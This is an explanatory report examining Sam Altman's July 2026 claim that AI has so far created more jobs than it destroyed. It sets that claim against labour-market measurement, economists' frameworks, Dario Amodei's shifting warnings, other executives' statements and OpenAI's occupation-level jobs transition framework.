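# Sam Altman's July 2026 claim that AI has so far created more jobs than it has destroyed

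## What Altman wrote and what "net job-creating" means

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote on X in July 2026 that he was "pretty sure" artificial intelligence had so far been net job-creating, meaning that it had created more jobs than it had destroyed. He added that he had not expected this. A year earlier, he had warned that many jobs would vanish, and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had predicted that half of all entry-level office jobs would disappear within five years, according to the Chinese financial news report *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

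The claim is hard to check because it compares the number of jobs today, which governments count every month, with the number that would exist without AI, which nobody can count.

### The post

*OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, quotes two phrases from the post, "pretty sure" and "This is not what I expected." It paraphrases the rest, and the important words "so far" appear only in that paraphrase.

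DoNews' *奥尔特曼称AI迄今创造新就业机会* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology site, dates the post to 12 July 2026 and carries the time 18:02. If that is Beijing time, it was three in the morning in San Francisco, and Altman may have posted on 11 July local time. DoNews discloses that an AI model generated the text, so the item deserves little weight on its own. It gives a plausible explanation for Altman's surprise, which is that he had thought AI as capable as today's would already have visibly damaged employment. It also reports that he complained of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway, and that he expected real displacement to grow over the next few years. He had made both points in February, and the model may have mixed old remarks with new ones.

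Neither outlet attributes a figure, study, country or starting date to Altman, and neither names a post he was answering. As reported, the claim is the hedged judgement of a well-placed executive whose company sells AI, so evidence for or against it has to come from other sources.

The tense of Altman's July claim also matters, because a claim about the past is in principle already true or false. The Decoder recasts it as a claim about the future. Its article opens by reporting that AI "could" create more jobs than it eliminates, and a picture caption refers to Altman adjusting his "forecast". Altman has made forecasts elsewhere. In an earlier post on X, reproduced in precariatmusings' *AI’s permanent underclass problem*, he called jobs doomerism "likely long-term wrong". In late May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse", as reported in Claims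 Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026).

At the same Sydney conference, Altman also made a claim about the past, though a weaker one than his July claim. TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* quotes him as having expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now". This concerns only losses, and AI could have destroyed fewer jobs than he feared but still more than it created. His July claim that the gains exceeded the losses requires knowing something about both.

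Altman's claim covers only the period up to now, so pessimistic forecasts do not contradict it. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for his scepticism about AI's productivity gains, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that 10 percent job displacement within the next decade was likely.

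### Net jobs, gross jobs and the counterfactual

Gross job creation is the number of jobs that exist because of AI. Gross job loss is the number of jobs AI has removed plus the number it has prevented, since a job that an employer never advertises counts as a loss just as a cut job does. Net job creation is gross creation minus gross loss.

There is another way to reach the same figure. Take actual employment and subtract the counterfactual, which is what employment would have been without AI:

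net effect of AI = actual employment − counterfactual employment

Suppose a country goes from 100.0 million jobs to 100.2 million over a few years. If population growth and a healthy economy would have brought it to 100.5 million without AI, then AI's net effect was a loss of 300,000 jobs, even though employment grew by 200,000. AI can also be net job-creating while employment falls. If a recession takes employment down to 99.6 million, but it would have fallen to 99.4 million without AI, then AI's net effect was a gain of 200,000 jobs.

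The same net loss of 300,000 jobs can involve very different amounts of upheaval. AI might have removed or prevented 700,000 jobs and created 400,000, or removed or prevented 5.3 million and created 5 million. In the second case, millions of people would have had to change occupation, move house or retrain. The term "net job-creating" does not indicate the amount of upheaval, the effect on pay, or whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

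The counterfactual is the weak point in any such calculation, because economists can only estimate it. In the example, the loss disappears if the estimate of 100.5 million is just 0.3 percent too high, and few forecasts of total employment several years out are that accurate.

Net job creation is also measured across a whole economy. If a law firm that uses AI wins clients from a rival and hires ten people, while the rival lets ten people go, the economy has gained no jobs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson raised this point about a study of companies that use AI heavily, in an exchange that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #176 Part 1* a few days before Altman's post. Mowshowitz himself objected that faster growth at such firms "does not mean AI net creates jobs".

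Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was eliminating about 16,000 more US jobs a month than it created, and later lowered the figure to about 11,000, according to an article carried by MetaTrader. Both estimates are net losses, whereas Altman claimed a net gain. The bank also counts roughly 9,000 new jobs a month in building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. If the 11,000 figure excludes those jobs, including them would reduce the monthly loss to about 2,000, so the size of the loss depends heavily on which jobs one attributes to AI.

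### Exposure

Most research compares occupations rather than estimating a national total. It ranks them by exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or, in some versions, that people are observed using it to do. If AI can handle four of a job's ten equally important tasks, the job's exposure is 40 percent. The researcher then checks whether employment in highly exposed occupations has fallen behind employment in the rest, using the less exposed occupations to approximate what would have happened without AI.

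This method is sensible but has two well-known problems. One is that something else may have affected the exposed occupations at the same time. The Decoder mentions a study by several universities which found that the slump among programmers and copywriters began in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who measured only from ChatGPT's release could wrongly attribute that slump to AI.

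A relative decline in jobs exposed to AI can be real, large and painful without showing whether AI has caused a net loss of jobs. Suppose two groups of occupations have a million workers each, and AI pushes 100,000 people out of the exposed group, all of whom find work in the other. Employment is then down 10 percent in the exposed group and up 10 percent in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points, but total employment has not changed.

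When a machine can do 40 percent of a job, what happens to that job depends on several opposing forces, so high exposure doesn't mean that the job is about to disappear.

### How automation changes the demand for workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the framework that most of this debate relies on, openly or not. They treat production as a set of tasks done by either people or machines, and examine what happens when machines take over some of them.

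The immediate result is the displacement effect, in which demand for workers falls because a machine now does their work. Popular fears about automation usually concern only this effect. For example, if a program drafts the contracts, the firm needs fewer hours from the people who drafted them.

But the contracts are now cheaper to produce. When cheaper production leads people to buy more, the resulting rise in demand for workers is called the productivity effect. Suppose the program halves the human hours each contract takes. If clients order as many contracts as before, total hours fall by half. If the price drops and clients order two and a half times as many, total hours rise by a quarter. Clients can also create work elsewhere by spending the money they save on something unrelated.

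The last effect is the new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, in which a technology creates work that did not exist before. The standard example is the spreadsheet. a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay published by a venture capital firm that invests in AI, estimates a gross loss of about 1 million bookkeeping jobs and a gain of about 1.5 million financial analyst jobs, which makes a net gain of about half a million. Crediting spreadsheets with that net gain assumes they caused both changes in full, but finance was also growing for other reasons, and banks would have hired some of those analysts anyway.

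AI is net job-creating when the productivity and new-task effects together outweigh displacement. The framework does not guarantee that they will. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but not good enough to make anything much cheaper. An automated telephone menu, for example, replaces call-centre staff but gives customers very little that would lead them to spend more.

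Optimists often reply to fears of job loss by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. According to Fortune (2026), this is the core of the a16z essay's argument, which holds that human wants are not fixed and that people find new things to want when one thing gets cheaper. That is correct, and it refutes the claim that automation must reduce employment, but data are needed to establish whether AI has increased it. Mowshowitz, going through a similar list of arguments, accepts that people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper, but notes that the total they pay for it can go up or down.

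Jobs building data centres don't fit neatly into this scheme. An electrician wiring a data centre is doing an old task, and her job comes from investment in AI rather than its use. But the job exists because of AI, so it counts under the definition above.

### What the official job figures measure

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two headline numbers each month, from separate surveys. One is payroll employment, which estimates the number of jobs by asking employers how many people are on their payrolls. Someone with two jobs is therefore counted twice. The estimate excludes self-employed people, so if a self-employed copywriter loses all her clients to AI, the payroll figure does not change.

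The unemployment rate, which comes from a survey of households, is the share of the labour force that has no job. The labour force is everyone who either has work or is looking for it. To count as looking, a person must generally have searched within the past four weeks. A graduate who cannot find a first job counts as unemployed for as long as she keeps applying. If she gives up and goes back to university, she leaves the labour force and the rate no longer includes her. This matters for AI because, as Mowshowitz notes, the early losses seem to come largely from employers not hiring rather than from firing.

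Neither number isolates AI's share, because interest rates, immigration and an ageing population also affect the totals. The Bureau does not ask employers how many people they would have hired without AI, and most could not say.

The possible effect is also small next to the totals. Goldman's figure of 11,000 jobs a month comes to about 130,000 a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The Bureau's margin of error for a single month's change in payrolls is over 100,000. But 130,000 jobs can be a significant share of a year's growth. In February 2026 the Bureau revised its count of job gains for 2025 down to 181,000, as Fortune (2026) reported. An AI effect could therefore account for much of the difference between a weak year and a decent one and still be impossible to detect in the monthly figures.

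### Four views of the record so far

With the counterfactual out of sight, informed people have come to different conclusions about the same few years.

Altman claims that AI has added jobs. In June 2026 he told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI most were also hiring most, while those blaming AI for layoffs tended to use it least, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*.

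Amodei now emphasizes that AI multiplies what each worker can produce. He says that even when AI automates 90 percent of a process, the remaining 10 percent creates new demand for people. Wallstreetcn reports that he still considers lasting unemployment a risk.

Others see no clear effect in either direction. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked at US household survey data from ChatGPT's release through March 2026. Fortune reported that the lab found no significant differences for people in jobs highly exposed to AI, either in how the mix of occupations was changing or in how long the unemployed stayed out of work. In EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), the economist Jed Kolko discussed the puzzle that AI is already visible in stock prices, investment and electricity demand, but not very much in labour markets.

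Brynjolfsson, by contrast, finds that AI has already reduced entry-level hiring. His research showed a 13 percent relative decline in employment for early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, while employment for most experienced workers held steady or grew. His result and the Yale Budget Lab's could both be correct, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their employment may barely change a national average.

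## How Altman's and Amodei's statements on jobs changed, 2023 to 2026

Altman has predicted both lost jobs and new ones since at least 2023. In 2026 he changed his view of how AI had already affected jobs. Amodei's position changed less than many news reports suggested. In May 2026 he described how automation could leave people with more to do, and a month later he warned again of lasting job loss.

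### Altman before 2026

In June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman said at an Economic Times event in India that the AI systems then available were "very good at doing tasks" but bad at doing whole jobs, according to Mollman's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are 'very good at doing tasks'* (2023). He compared a programmer using them to the manager of a team of extremely junior developers, each of whom could handle only a one-minute task. He said some jobs would go away but "there will be new, better jobs", even if they were hard to imagine yet.

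His main worry was speed. He thought people could adapt to almost any change in the labour market over two generations, but that AI might bring change faster than that. The Decoder quotes him warning earlier that the impact could come so fast that it was "potentially a little scary". In March 2023 he had suggested universal basic income, a flat government payment to everyone whether or not they work, as a "cushion" during the transition.

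By 2025 Altman was talking more bluntly about job losses. "A lot of jobs will go away," he told his brother Jack on the Uncapped podcast that June, as quoted in Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (2026). But he added that people had always been good at finding new things to do, and that he did not believe this would ever run out.

In August 2025 Altman told the podcast host Cleo Abram that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history*, 2025). He was optimistic about young people and said he worried less about the 22-year-old than about the 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain. So far, Brynjolfsson's findings on early-career workers suggest that the younger group is more at risk.

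Neither of these 2025 remarks included a number or a date, so when Altman later said he had expected more damage by then, there was no precise forecast to measure his error against.

### Altman in 2026

In February 2026, Altman still expected AI to harm employment. He expected its real effect on jobs to "begin to be palpable" over the next few years, Fortune reported, though he also said that this technological revolution, like earlier ones, would give people new kinds of work.

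On 26 May, Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney by video that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic consequences. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said of entry-level office jobs, and he attributed his mistake partly to underrating how much people care about dealing with other people. According to Claims Journal, he cited no job figures. He also defended his earlier warnings, calling job loss a real risk and adding "it still may". He criticised his competitors, some of whom, he said, "advocate or talk about" a jobs apocalypse that he did not expect.

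The February and May statements are compatible, because the February one was about the next few years and the May one was about the years up to then. The bigger change came about six weeks after Sydney, when Altman claimed in his July post that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed.

Also in July, Altman predicted on the Relentless podcast that people in a world with superintelligence would be "much busier" than they had imagined, as Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to ...* (2026). This forecast about hours and effort is consistent with his claim about jobs but does not support it, since people with jobs can get busier even as the number of jobs falls.

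On David Senra's podcast on 23 August, Altman offered another explanation for his mistake. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had thought that AI would quickly upend the software industry. He admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. He gave himself as an example: he has Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, but he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list much as he did twenty years ago.

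That explanation sits awkwardly with the July post. If firms have been slow to change how they work, it is easy to see why AI has not yet destroyed many jobs. But slow adoption also limits the jobs AI could have created by making things cheaper, and it suggests that some of the losses are merely late. (Jobs building data centres are an exception, because companies build ahead of demand.)

By October Altman was again talking about large losses of existing work. He said in an interview with Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect (Fore, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*, 2026). He did not take back the July claim, which concerned only the past.

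Altman's most recent long interview, on the a16z podcast in early December, was mostly about subjects other than jobs. The Chinese news site ifeng's list of topics includes encryption, self-improving AI, falling prices and robots, but not employment. Altman said "We are on the eve of the singularity," the point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee, and that AI's acceleration of mathematics and science had made history an unreliable guide. In February he had relied on history when he said that people would find new kinds of jobs, as they had in every technological revolution. That reassurance is weaker if history is now a poor guide to work as well as to science.

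### Amodei's warnings before and after May 2026

In May 2025, Amodei made his best-known forecast, telling Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the risk. The fullest chronology of his later statements is in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

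In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay that described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI would displace less skilled people first and then move up through higher levels of skill, and that it could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. He was warning of a risk he thought people could still manage, and near the start of the essay he rejected "doomerism", calling the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

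In May 2026 Amodei made remarks that many journalists took for a change of position. On stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", which makes them about ten times as productive.

This is more hopeful than anything in the January essay, but Amodei did not promise that jobs would survive. He also said that companies adopting AI can either do the same work with fewer resources, "and that leads to things like layoffs", or do more with what they have, which "requires creativity". The quotation comes from a Wall Street Journal article summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*.

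Anthropic had not changed its message either. In the week of Altman's Sydney appearance, its co-founder Chris Olah told an AI ethics conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* cited the two appearances as evidence of how far apart the companies were. That same week, Rogelberg wrote that Altman and Amodei were both admitting they had been wrong. Altman had said so explicitly, but her article quotes no such admission from Amodei.

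In June, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It begins with how much faster technology moves than politics. He noted that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier, and that by mid-2026 they were writing most of the code at major AI companies. He raised the prospect that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss", and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because it replicates human thinking so broadly.

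Lichtenberg reads the passage as a statement about what might happen. Business Today (2026) went too far in taking it to mean that Amodei believes the losses are not temporary. Anthropic was similarly cautious that month. It wrote in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology" and that it could not say how much. It added, "We are not seeking job displacement."

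Amodei's proposals in June covered both mild and severe outcomes. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked for better data on displacement, incentives to slow it, and something like a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) adds that the money would come from taxing "relevant companies", presumably including his own, or from a higher capital gains tax. Anthropic's policy page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes a plan for a "10% scenario" (apparently 10 percent unemployment), centred on expanded unemployment insurance, and a separate plan for unprecedented unemployment. These plans suggest that Amodei had not dropped his forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

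He also explained in the June essay why he keeps issuing warnings, saying that he was not "trying to be a 'prophet of doom'" and wanted governments and companies to have "the best chance to adapt and respond". Wallstreetcn presented this as his reason for changing his attitude, but it reads much more naturally as a defence of the original warnings.

Some reports also exaggerated Amodei's original forecast, which made his later remarks look like a bigger retreat. His forecast was about half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, but Rogelberg gave it as half of white-collar jobs. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) gave the idea that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called "ridiculous" as half of all jobs.

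Reports that Amodei simply reversed his position are wrong. Lichtenberg's description, that he "moderated somewhat" in May and "reescalated" in June, is much closer. Even that may overstate the change, because Amodei's May argument is compatible with his January warning. The May argument was about AI doing 90 percent of a job, and the January warning was about AI that can do all of it.

The window for Amodei's forecast runs from one to five years after May 2025, so it stays open until 2030. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, just after the first year ended, so the fastest version of the forecast has failed. The slower versions remain untested. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far and expected no noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment over the following year. If he is right, the forecast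 could come true only in the later part of its window.

Amodei has continued to discuss jobs since then. Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026), published on 25 November, reports a warning from him about entry-level office work, but the warning is so close to the 2025 forecast that it may simply repeat it. Two reports from December are better evidence. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he wrote on X on 6 December that the American AI industry should not pause development on its own, though a global pause that included China was worth trying for. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), a brief item from 7 December, reports him as saying that risks to employment could limit how fast the United States puts AI to use.

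### Other executives

Many other business leaders became more optimistic over the same period. On 6 July 2026, a few days before Altman's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that technology executives were switching from apocalyptic predictions about jobs to hopeful ones. One example was Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had cut about 8,000 jobs in May. He said "in theory there should be more jobs in the future, not less", provided that businesses made people more productive faster than they automated work.

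The Journal also cited a survey by EY-Parthenon, a consulting firm. In January 2025, 46 percent of chief executives expected AI to lead to major job losses. By May 2026, 20 percent did, PYMNTS reported.

The first of those figures predates Amodei's Axios interview by four months, so the interview cannot have given executives the idea. The survey measures expectations, not how many jobs AI had created or destroyed. Chief executives who plan to cut staff may also prefer not to say so. Still, a fall of 26 percentage points in 16 months is large, and most chief executives run companies that buy AI rather than sell it.

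Ford is one buyer of AI that has changed course. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace nearly half of US white-collar workers. Wallstreetcn reports that Ford has since hired several hundred engineers because it needed people with deep technical expertise to check the quality of its automated tools' output.

David Solomon of Goldman Sachs had been arguing since at least late 2025 that the panic over jobs was overblown, so he had nothing to retract. He reasoned that the American economy had created new jobs after every earlier disruption.

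### Share listings, public hostility and the labour market

The timing of the new optimism made people suspicious. In May 2026 OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for an initial public offering that could value it at $1 trillion, and Anthropic was reportedly planning its own. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* noted that the softer talk came just before these expected listings and during a surge of public hostility to AI, and advised readers to consider when executives make their predictions as well as what they predict.

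The economist Paul Krugman has a more detailed theory, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Everyone agrees that you hate AI*. Krugman thinks the original doom-laden talk was a financial strategy that dazzled investors and frightened businesses into adopting AI quickly. He argues that the companies realised only later that people would turn against a technology whose makers kept promising devastation, and that this would be a serious problem for them.

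The hostility is real. The same article mentions a survey of 24,000 adults in 30 countries, in which people almost everywhere viewed AI more favourably than Americans did. The investor Mark Cuban warned AI companies that this resentment could keep them from building the data centres they need. On Senra's podcast, Altman complained that AI developers had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits, after years of talking about extinction and disappearing jobs (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, 2026).

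But the listings and the public hostility may give executives different incentives. If Krugman is right that frightening forecasts attracted investors, a company about to sell shares has a reason to keep making them, because a product that can replace half of a client's junior staff sounds very valuable. The public backlash gives executives a reason to soften their tone, with or without a listing.

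Amodei's record also counts against the theory. His company faced the same public and was looking ahead to its own listing, yet in June he talked about enduring job loss and a tax on AI companies. Some critics call his warnings "doom marketing", but if Altman's optimism and Amodei's pessimism both count as proof of a sales pitch, the theory will fit anything either of them says.

The simpler explanation is that the labour market had not behaved as they predicted. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told the Journal that the executives may have noticed that the labour market was not imploding as they had expected, or may have realised that it was "simply bad business" to tell people that their product would destroy the economy. The same executive could easily have done both.

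Some evidence supports the first explanation. On 25 April 2026, a month before Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI published *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, a study of 921 occupations that cover 148 million US jobs. The company's researchers wrote that the early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern", so Altman's employees had put something like his Sydney position in writing before he voiced it. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to publish the study, so it cannot rule out the cynical explanation. The EY-Parthenon survey is better evidence, because the executives' expectations fell even though very few of them can have been preparing to list an AI company.

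The quiet labour market explains what Altman said in Sydney much better than what he wrote in July. Low unemployment is a good reason to admit that job losses were smaller than expected. To claim a net gain, Altman needed either further evidence of jobs gained or a willingness to treat the absence of visible harm as a net benefit. The suspicion about his motives applies most strongly to the claim of a net gain.

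Even the worst motives on Altman's part would not make his claim false, because whether AI has added jobs depends on what employers did. His motives do affect how much anyone should learn from the post. For example, a reader might at first think the claim is as likely to be true as false. If Altman had a 90 percent chance of posting it if it were true and a 60 percent chance if it were false, the post should raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 60 percent. If the listing made him equally likely to post it either way, the reader's confidence should stay at 50 percent. It should fall below that only if he was more likely to post the claim when it was false, and nobody has given a reason to think so.

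The same reasoning applies to Amodei, whom critics accuse of advertising his product's power, and to Huang, who dismisses the warnings and whose company sells AI chips.

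## Altman's case that AI has added jobs

Altman's July post gave no argument for the claim, but he made most of one in interviews before and after it. He thinks AI has destroyed few jobs because people like dealing with people, the models can do tasks but not whole jobs, and companies change slowly. Meanwhile, the companies that use AI most have been hiring. If the losses are small enough, even modest gains would make AI a net creator of jobs.

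The logic is sound. But nearly all of Altman's evidence is about the losses, and he has said much less about the gains.

### Why AI has destroyed few jobs

Altman changed his mind partly because of his experience using an AI to answer his Slack messages and email. The AI identified itself as "Sam's AI". He later went back to answering some of the messages himself and concluded that "we really do care about our interactions with people", according to Claims Journal. He could not imagine handing over answering messages, a large part of his work, any time soon. The following Monday, he told CNBC that customers prefer to buy from people and that most viewers want to know who is behind the videos they watch, according to Outlook Business.

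One chief executive's messages are weak evidence about the labour market. People who write to Altman want to deal with Altman himself, and few of them would care as much about who processes their insurance claim. Altman conceded a large exception in May, when he said customer support jobs would mostly disappear, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*.

By August, Altman was also giving a different explanation for answering his own email. He told Senra that something in his mind was "encoded" to treat such chores as work, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. If he answers email only out of habit, AI could take over that part of his job once he loses the habit, but he would keep doing it for a long time if the reason is that other people value it.

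In the CNBC interview, Altman also said he had underestimated how "jagged" the models would be, meaning that they do some things extremely well and others badly, including supervising long, complex tasks. He regretted a December 2025 press release in which OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-5.2 "outperforms professionals across 44 occupations". He wished the company had written "at small tasks in 44 occupations", according to *Sam Altman Says Companies Embracing AI the Most Are Actually Hiring* (2026).

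The correction matters because even if a program beats an accountant at one spreadsheet exercise, her employer can't easily dismiss her, since somebody still has to choose the exercise and notice when the answer is wrong.

This protection is weakening, though. AI has moved well beyond the one-minute tasks that Altman described in 2023. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about the first half of 2026. This counts the tasks people requested, and Codex may not have finished them all. On 2 November Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had mostly been unable to do a lot of white-collar jobs at the start of the year, and "now it mostly can do a lot of parts of that", as quoted in The Express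 Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026).

Altman's claim is about the past, so none of this undermines it. If the models could handle only short tasks until recently, that helps explain why job losses were small until then, whatever they can do now.

Altman told Senra that change is slow because people "keep buying from the same company". His example was Blockbuster, the video rental chain, whose customers kept coming after Netflix began mailing DVDs. He welcomed the delay because he thought it would make the transition smoother.

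OpenAI has data on the size of the delay. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, compared the tasks AI could affect with the tasks that appear in work-related ChatGPT conversations. In the occupations most at risk of automation, AI could affect tasks that fill 90 percent of working time, but actual use corresponded to only about 24 percent. The data cover consumer accounts in the second half of 2025 and leave out companies' own AI systems, so the true figure is probably higher, but the gap is wide enough to support Altman's point.

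### The hiring Altman sees

Altman's other reason, which he gave to CNBC, is that the heaviest adopters of AI he knows are also hiring the most. Wallstreetcn reported that a study of nearly 22,000 US companies by the financial technology firm Ramp and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs found a similar pattern. However, a company that is already growing may simply have more money to spend on AI. The companies Altman knows are also an unusual sample. In the CNBC interview, he said he remained unsure how AI would ultimately affect employment.

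Other executives have tried to explain why AI would lead to more hiring. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argues that automation delivers the same value more cheaply and so raises demand for the people who provide it, a version of the Jevons paradox. Zuckerberg's conditional hope for more jobs also depends on productivity. Solomon supports his appeal to history with the 145 percent growth in US civilian employment since 1962, as Rogelberg reported.

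Solomon's figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the adult population more than doubled over the same period. OpenAI (2025) used a better statistic, that most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the study behind it ends in 2018, so those occupations had 78 years to appear, while Altman's claim covers the less than four years since ChatGPT's release.

Levie's argument is the most useful here because economists can check it one occupation at a time, and OpenAI has tried roughly that.

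### OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework

The framework, from OpenAI's April 2026 study, sorts 921 occupations by what AI is likely to do to them in the near term, since exposure alone is a poor guide to which jobs are in danger. Richmond's three questions work like a flowchart:

1. Can AI do a meaningful share of the work? If not, the occupation faces less immediate change.
2. If AI makes the work cheaper, will customers buy enough extra to keep at least as many people busy? If so, the occupation could grow with AI.
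3. If demand won't grow that much, is a person still central to doing the work or taking responsibility for it? If so, the occupation will reorganise, perhaps with fewer people. If not, it is at high risk of automation.

The table shows the results, along with Richmond's figures for AI use and unemployment. Each job count is the relevant share multiplied by the 148 million US jobs the study covers.

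| Group | Share of jobs | Jobs (millions) | Working time AI could affect | Working time matched by ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 27 | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 36 | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 18 | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

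Lawyers are an example of this sorting. AI can already draft contracts and summarise evidence, so their jobs count as exposed. The next test is whether cheaper legal work would bring in enough new business to make up for the hours saved. Suppose AI cuts the hours needed for a typical piece of legal work by 10 percent, and law firms pass on the whole saving by cutting their prices 10 percent. The effect on employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

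If the elasticity is 0.5, clients buy 5 percent more legal work, and total hours fall by 5.5 percent (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945). If it is 1.5, clients buy 15 percent more, and total hours rise by 3.5 percent (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). Total hours stay the same at an elasticity of about 1.1.

OpenAI gives lawyers as a plausible example of an occupation that will reorganise. This implies that demand for legal work will not grow enough to absorb the time AI saves, but the profession will survive because the law reserves much of the work for licensed people.

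The example also depends on firms passing on the whole saving. If they keep half of it as profit, prices fall by only 5 percent, and total hours fall by about 3 percent even with an elasticity of 1.5.

Good measurements of elasticity don't exist for most of the 921 occupations, so Richmond used OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, to estimate how much more of an occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if the price fell 10 percent and the quality stayed the same. In these estimates, demand was among the least responsive to price for firefighters and home health aides, and among the most responsive for graphic designers and software developers.

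Richmond calls these estimates "rough indicators" and finds them largely consistent with published research. The match is poor for teachers. The model's estimates run from 0.3 to 0.45, while the published Wisconsin figure that Richmond cites is 0.72.

Accounts of the framework also differ on where some large occupations belong. OpenAI's web summary lists software developers and teachers among the jobs that will reorganise, which for developers could mean fewer jobs. An article carried by Morningstar lists software engineering among the jobs that could grow and education among those facing less immediate change.

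The early evidence in the last two columns of the table fits neither side's view well. Unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points among people in the jobs least exposed to AI and by 0.3 points in each of the other groups, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were already putting large numbers of exposed workers out of work. But Altman's claim suggests that the jobs that could grow with AI would do better than the jobs most at risk, and they did not, even though ChatGPT use was about equally high in both. The rates also exclude graduates who have never had a job, because Richmond classified unemployed people by their last occupation.

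About 42 percent of jobs are in occupations where AI probably reduces the number of workers needed, and only 12 percent are in occupations that could grow. OpenAI stresses that these shares are not forecasts of job losses. But if AI cut employment by 1 percent in the first group, it would have to raise employment by 3.5 percent in the second to break even.

Altman's point about human company wouldn't help much here. Richmond counts a person as necessary where the law, physical work or a relationship such as teaching requires one. Richmond leaves out the looser preference for talking to a human, but acknowledges that many customers have it even where AI could do almost all of a customer service job. Counting this preference might move customer service representatives from the high-risk group to the group that will reorganise. It would not by itself move them to the group that could grow, because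 that depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

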